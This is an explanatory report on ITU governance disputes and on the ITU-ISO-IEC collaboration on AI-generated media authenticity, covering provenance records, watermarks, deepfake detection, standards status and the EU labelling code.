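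Control is the more political side of the dispute. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026), a commentary by a former US official who worked on Internet governance, says Russia and China have favoured top-down government control of the Internet. Diplomats made a similar complaint about Russia to Reuters, whose report The Moscow Times published as *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). These accounts come largely from critics of the two governments, and they do not explain why India or Malaysia would support an ITU role in AI safety.

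The focus group on AI agents is already testing the compromise reached in Resolution 101. In 2024 members declined to tell ITU-T to work on AI trustworthiness, but less than two years later a group under Study Group 17 set out to do so for agents that shop, negotiate and operate critical infrastructure. Study Group 17 can argue that identity and security are within its mandate, to which the assembly had just formally added public key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity. But benchmarks for an agent's behaviour come close to the work that negotiators kept out of the resolution. Opponents would have to object in the study group itself, since such a focus group does not need the assembly's approval.

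### What governments agreed in Doha

The Plenipotentiary Conference ran from 9 to 27 November 2026. Representatives of 179 member states attended, and 158 states signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. Gibson listed the main outcomes in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). On AI, governments agreed to promote secure and interoperable use and to support international standards that make information and communication technologies more efficient and resilient. They also promised to help developing countries build AI skills and to advance AI-enabled cities and communities.

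This wording is close to that of Resolution 101 and again presents AI mainly as a way to improve communications. It does not mention a general mandate for AI safety, but it is only a summary, and the resolutions themselves could contain instructions it omits.

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them. It is therefore not publicly known whether governments revised Resolution 214, the AI resolution they adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The closing announcement also left out how governments settled the wider disputes over the ITU's role in the Internet.

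## What does the ITU, ISO and IEC collaboration do about watermarking and deepfakes?

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) is a forum on standards for identifying AI-generated and altered media. Its participants map existing standards, look for missing ones and advise governments. They do not adopt standards, so a body such as ITU-T, ISO or an industry coalition has to write any that are missing.

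### How AMAS began and who runs it

AMAS grew out of a workshop on deepfakes and AI watermarking that the ITU held on 31 May 2024, during the AI for Good summit. The workshop led to a decision to set up a lasting collaboration under the World Standards Cooperation, the ITU's partnership with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), according to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*.

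The forum's four objectives appear in ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*:

- to give standards organisations a place to discuss priorities
- to map technical standards, including those on watermarking, provenance and deepfake detection
- to identify gaps where new standards are needed
- to support government policy, for example on privacy, authorship and consumer rights

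Participants divide the work into three "pillars": technical, communication and policy. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, a Swiss professor who heads the JPEG image standards committee, lead the technical pillar. Mike Mullane of IEC leads communication, and Cindy Parokkil of ISO leads policy.

The management consists of representatives of ITU, ISO, IEC, JPEG, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. They elect a chair and at least three vice-chairs for renewable two-year terms. The chair is Alessandra Sala, who directs AI and data science at the stock-image company Shutterstock and is president of the non-profit Women in AI. The bureau provided the secretariat for the first year, and the job was then to rotate annually among ITU, ISO and IEC.

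AMAS makes decisions by consensus. If its experts found no standard for watermarking synthetic speech, they could write to ITU-T about the gap, but an ITU-T member would still have to propose the work.

### Provenance, watermarks and detection

A provenance record accompanies a file and describes who made it, with what tool and how it later changed. C2PA develops the best-known format, Content Credentials. When someone exports a picture, the software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the hash and the record with a private key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the picture has changed since signing, the hashes will not match.

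Software can drop these records when it converts or resizes a file. A missing record is little evidence that a photograph is fake, since many genuine ones never had a record. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but the signer may have staged the scene or lied about it.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can pick up. In AMAS's policy paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards*, Buttle and Parokkil (2025) distinguish robust watermarks, which survive compression and resizing, from fragile ones, which break when someone alters the file and so reveal tampering.

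Heavy editing can weaken even a robust watermark. A stronger signal survives more editing but is more likely to damage the picture. Someone could also add a false watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Each company may use its own watermark, so a viewer who does not know which generator made a picture may have to try several detectors, and none will find anything if the generator added no watermark.

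Deepfake detection works without the creator's cooperation. A model examines the file for signs such as inconsistent shadows, odd blinking or lips that do not match the speech. The result is an estimate, and it can become less reliable as new generators stop making the mistakes the detector learned to spot. Buttle and Parokkil describe a "back and forth war" with people who try to avoid detection.

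Even an accurate detector can mislead if fakes are rare. Suppose a news agency checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-generated, with a detector that correctly identifies 95 per cent of both real and generated pictures. It would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 genuine pictures, so only about one in six flagged pictures would be fake.

The non-profit Partnership on AI argues in *Advancing transparency of AI-generated media in the EU Code of Practice* for combining methods, because each has weaknesses. C2PA's "durable" Content Credentials do this by adding a watermark and a fingerprint to the signed record. A fingerprint is a code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely. If the record disappears, software can use the watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy.

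### One image from creation to a viewer's check

Suppose a designer asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station.

1. The generator embeds a watermark and attaches a signed record stating that AI made the picture. The company that runs it also stores a copy of the record and a fingerprint.
2. The designer crops the picture in an editing program. If the program supports Content Credentials, it adds the change to the record and signs the new version. A program without that support may discard the record or leave one that no longer matches.
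3. The designer posts the picture as an illustration. The social network compresses it and drops the record, but the watermark survives.
4. Another user copies the picture and reposts it as a news photograph.
5. A viewer checks the repost and finds no record. If the viewer's software recognises the watermark or fingerprint, it can retrieve the stored record and show that AI made the picture. Otherwise the viewer has only a detector's estimate.

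The viewer gets a clear answer only if the generator and the checking software support compatible systems. Common standards matter most here because the companies that run the generator, the editing program and the social network may never have dealt with one another.

None of these methods can show whether the station flooded. If the second user had posted a genuine photograph of an older flood, the file could have passed every check even though the caption was false. Buttle and Parokkil call this "false context" and consider it a powerful form of misinformation even though the technology is simple.

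### The 2025 map of standards

AMAS launched its policy paper and a technical paper in Geneva on 11 July 2025, according to a press release in EEJournal (2025). The technical paper sorts standards into five categories. The Japanese Standards Association's bilingual edition is titled *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*.

| Category | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Recording a file's origin and history | PROV, a 2013 model for describing how a file was created, changed and distributed |
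| Trust and authenticity | Showing that a file is genuine and nobody has tampered with it | H.MMAUTH, an ITU-T draft on signing video |
| Asset identifiers | Giving a file a unique code | ISO 24138, the International Standard Content Code |
| Rights declarations | Stating how others may use a file | TDM Reservation Protocol, for opting out of text and data mining |
| Watermarking | Marking a file to show its origin, owner or use of AI | IEEE P3361, a draft on testing how robust watermarks are |

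ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* refers to more than 35 standards in six categories, while the paper has 34 numbered entries. The sixth category is probably "other", a column in the paper's chart for items that fit none of the other five.

The paper has no separate category for deepfake detection, although AMAS's terms of reference list it alongside watermarking and provenance. The closest entry is H.VADS, an ITU-T draft on how to assess services that detect fake video. The paper has little to help a regulator decide which detectors to trust.

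The paper calls for harmonising overlapping standards, making systems work together and exploring new watermarking techniques for synthetic media, but it does not list specific missing standards or propose who should write them. Under the terms of reference, the technical pillar is also meant to analyse how widely industry has adopted each standard, but the entries give only details such as the publisher, status and type of media.

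Some descriptions are of little use. Eight entries, including the one on testing watermarks, end with the same claim that content will be easy to identify and retrieve. Another entry is a 2012 review of research on watermarking medical images, not a standard.

According to the disclaimer, the secretariats of IEC, ISO and ITU prepared the paper, and it has not gone through the three organisations' formal approval processes. It is not an official standard and does not necessarily reflect their members' views. The policy paper has the same disclaimer. The bureau therefore helped produce both papers, but ITU-T's members adopted neither.

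### Where the standards stood

The technical paper is more useful as a record of work in progress. This was the position in July 2025:

| Standard | Organisation | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y.3054 | ITU-T | Trust-based media services | Published in 2018 |
| X.ig-dw | ITU-T Study Group 17 | Guidelines for digital watermarking | Temporary document |
| H.MMAUTH | ITU-T Study Group 21 | Signing video to prove its source | In progress |
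| H.VADS | ITU-T Study Group 21 | Assessing video detection services | In progress |
| H.274, version 4 | ITU-T with ISO and IEC | Carrying provenance information in coded video | In progress |
| ISO 22144 | ISO | Content Credentials | Committee draft |
| JPEG Trust, part 1 | ISO and IEC | Framework for trust in images and other media | Published in 2025, with a second edition in progress |
| JPEG Trust, part 2 | ISO and IEC | Ready-made trust profiles | In progress |
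| JPEG Trust, part 3 | ISO and IEC | Watermarking | Started |

X.ig-dw covers images and video. The paper lists it as "Published, but temporary" and links to a document from a Study Group 17 meeting in September 2024. ITU-T calls meeting papers "temporary documents", so this was a working text, not an approved Recommendation.

H.MMAUTH would let a government or news organisation sign a video stream with a private key. Viewers would get the matching public key from an independent source, such as a trust centre, not from the video itself. Otherwise a forger could sign a fake and supply a key that appeared to confirm it.

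ISO 22144 may have the largest practical effect because it would turn C2PA's industry specification into a formal international standard. A government that prefers international standards in its laws or tenders could then cite it. But C2PA already had more than 300 members, so companies did not have to wait for ISO before using Content Credentials.

JPEG Trust combines provenance with detection and fact-checking, and lets users decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. For example, a newspaper might require a signed record from the camera before it prints a photograph, while an advertising agency might accept AI-generated pictures if their labels are accurate.

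### Advice for governments

Buttle and Parokkil wrote their policy paper mainly for policymakers and regulators. They organise it around preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. Prevention includes labels, watermarks, provenance records and public education. Responses range from penalties to ways for people to challenge decisions about their content.

The regulatory options matrix is meant to help governments choose what to regulate, whether to make the rules voluntary or mandatory, and how much effort to require. In their instructions for using the paper, Buttle and Parokkil describe a colour-coded matrix of standards, guidance and regulations that offer different levels of assurance. They write that assurance increases as a government combines more of these.

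That rule can mislead. Two standards for signed metadata add little protection against a platform that deletes all metadata, because it deletes both records. A signed record and a watermark work better together because they fail in different ways.

An election commission worried about deepfakes of candidates could first use the paper's checklists to decide which content to cover, which ministries to involve, what penalties to set and who would enforce the rules. It could then use them to plan for each risk, for example by teaching voters about deepfakes, monitoring for fakes during the campaign and debunking them on official channels. The matrix would help it choose standards. To examine a suspicious file, staff could use other checklists covering its source, metadata and signs of editing, or a shorter version when time is limited.

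The watermarking checklist has practical questions about cost, licences and ease of use. It also advises buyers to test whether a watermark resists forgery and whether the detector still finds it after someone changes the file. That advice is more useful than the list of 11 suppliers that follows. Several specialise in protecting confidential documents or tracing pirated broadcasts, and only the entry for Google DeepMind's SynthID mentions AI-generated content.

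Buttle and Parokkil also recommend that governments consider certification schemes with independent testing. Certification could help buyers compare products whose makers all promise reliable results, but it would first require agreed tests. The drafts on watermark robustness and video detection services could provide some of these tests.

### What AMAS added in 2026

In July 2026 AMAS published a survey of generative AI laws in different regions and an updated technical paper. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala wrote that the survey shows how governments are responding to synthetic media and where their approaches are starting to converge. She described the updated paper as a stronger foundation for making systems work together. Her announcement does not mention any new standard from AMAS's work.

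Sala also called for deepfake legislation to formally include media literacy. She argued that it protects freedom of expression because it helps people question what they see instead of relying only on takedowns. Literacy also helps with genuine pictures that have false captions, which watermarks cannot expose.

AMAS has also begun supporting practical tools. University researchers in its one-year associate programme built AMITO, a service on Telegram and WhatsApp that people can send suspicious pictures or videos to. Sala's *From deepfakes to digital trust* says AMITO checks provenance, metadata, signs of manipulation and public sources, then explains the evidence and its uncertainties in plain language. This design is sensible because a single check often fails, but Sala gave no figures on AMITO's accuracy or number of users.

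Another team made an interactive map of laws on AI-generated content. They hope to develop it into a "compliance passport", a machine-readable file that would travel with a picture across borders. They plan to base the passport on C2PA's specification.

### Do lawmakers and companies rely on AMAS?

The best test so far is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and requires users such as businesses to label deepfakes. On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code on how to comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *New EU guidance on AI transparency* explains that the duties applied from 2 August, but a deal on amending the Act gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December.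 Companies that do not follow the code may face closer scrutiny and have to justify their own methods.

Providers that sign the code commit to using both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concluded that only C2PA's technology met the requirements for signed metadata. IPTC has an interest in the subject, since it publishes its own photo metadata standard.

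IPTC's full analysis, reproduced in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), does not mention AMAS, and neither does the Commission's announcement. This suggests that AMAS had little direct influence on the code, although its participants could have shaped it in other ways. Independent experts wrote the code in a process run by the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Organisations could join the working groups directly, as the Partnership on AI did.

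Some rules predate AMAS, so they could not have cited it. China's rules requiring labels on synthetic media date from 2023. Buttle and Parokkil note that the EU's 2022 code on disinformation identified C2PA as a possible way to make content more transparent.

Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on C2PA's steering committee, where they can shape the specification they may later build into their products, so they have little need to learn about it through AMAS.

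### Is a coordinating forum worthwhile?

The case for AMAS, like that for the AI standards exchange database, is strongest for governments with few specialists. Standards on media authenticity overlap. Content Credentials, for example, appear in the technical paper under both C2PA and ISO. A good map of these standards could keep a small regulator from writing a national standard that no software supports.

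AMAS also brings together people who might not otherwise meet. Its vice-chairs include Rosenthol of Adobe and Li Wenyu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. The human rights group WITNESS takes part too. A group like this may notice problems that software companies overlook, such as a provenance record that reveals who filmed police abuse.

Critics could reply that the people who matter most already meet elsewhere. C2PA develops its specification, the JPEG committee writes JPEG Trust and ITU-T's study groups draft Recommendations, all without AMAS's permission. If AMAS only summarises their work, its papers will date quickly. Its technical leaders also help run the bodies whose standards they are mapping, which gives them expert knowledge but may make them less inclined to point out those standards' weaknesses.

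The EU code requires signatories to provide free ways to check whether their systems made a piece of content, but a viewer may not know which company's detector to use. Signatories must solve this by 2 February 2027, either with a public industry standard for sending each query to the right detector or with a readable marker in the content that identifies the detector. AMAS could bring the companies and standards bodies together to compare solutions, though the companies could also settle the matter among themselves. Sala's July announcement did not mention the deadline.
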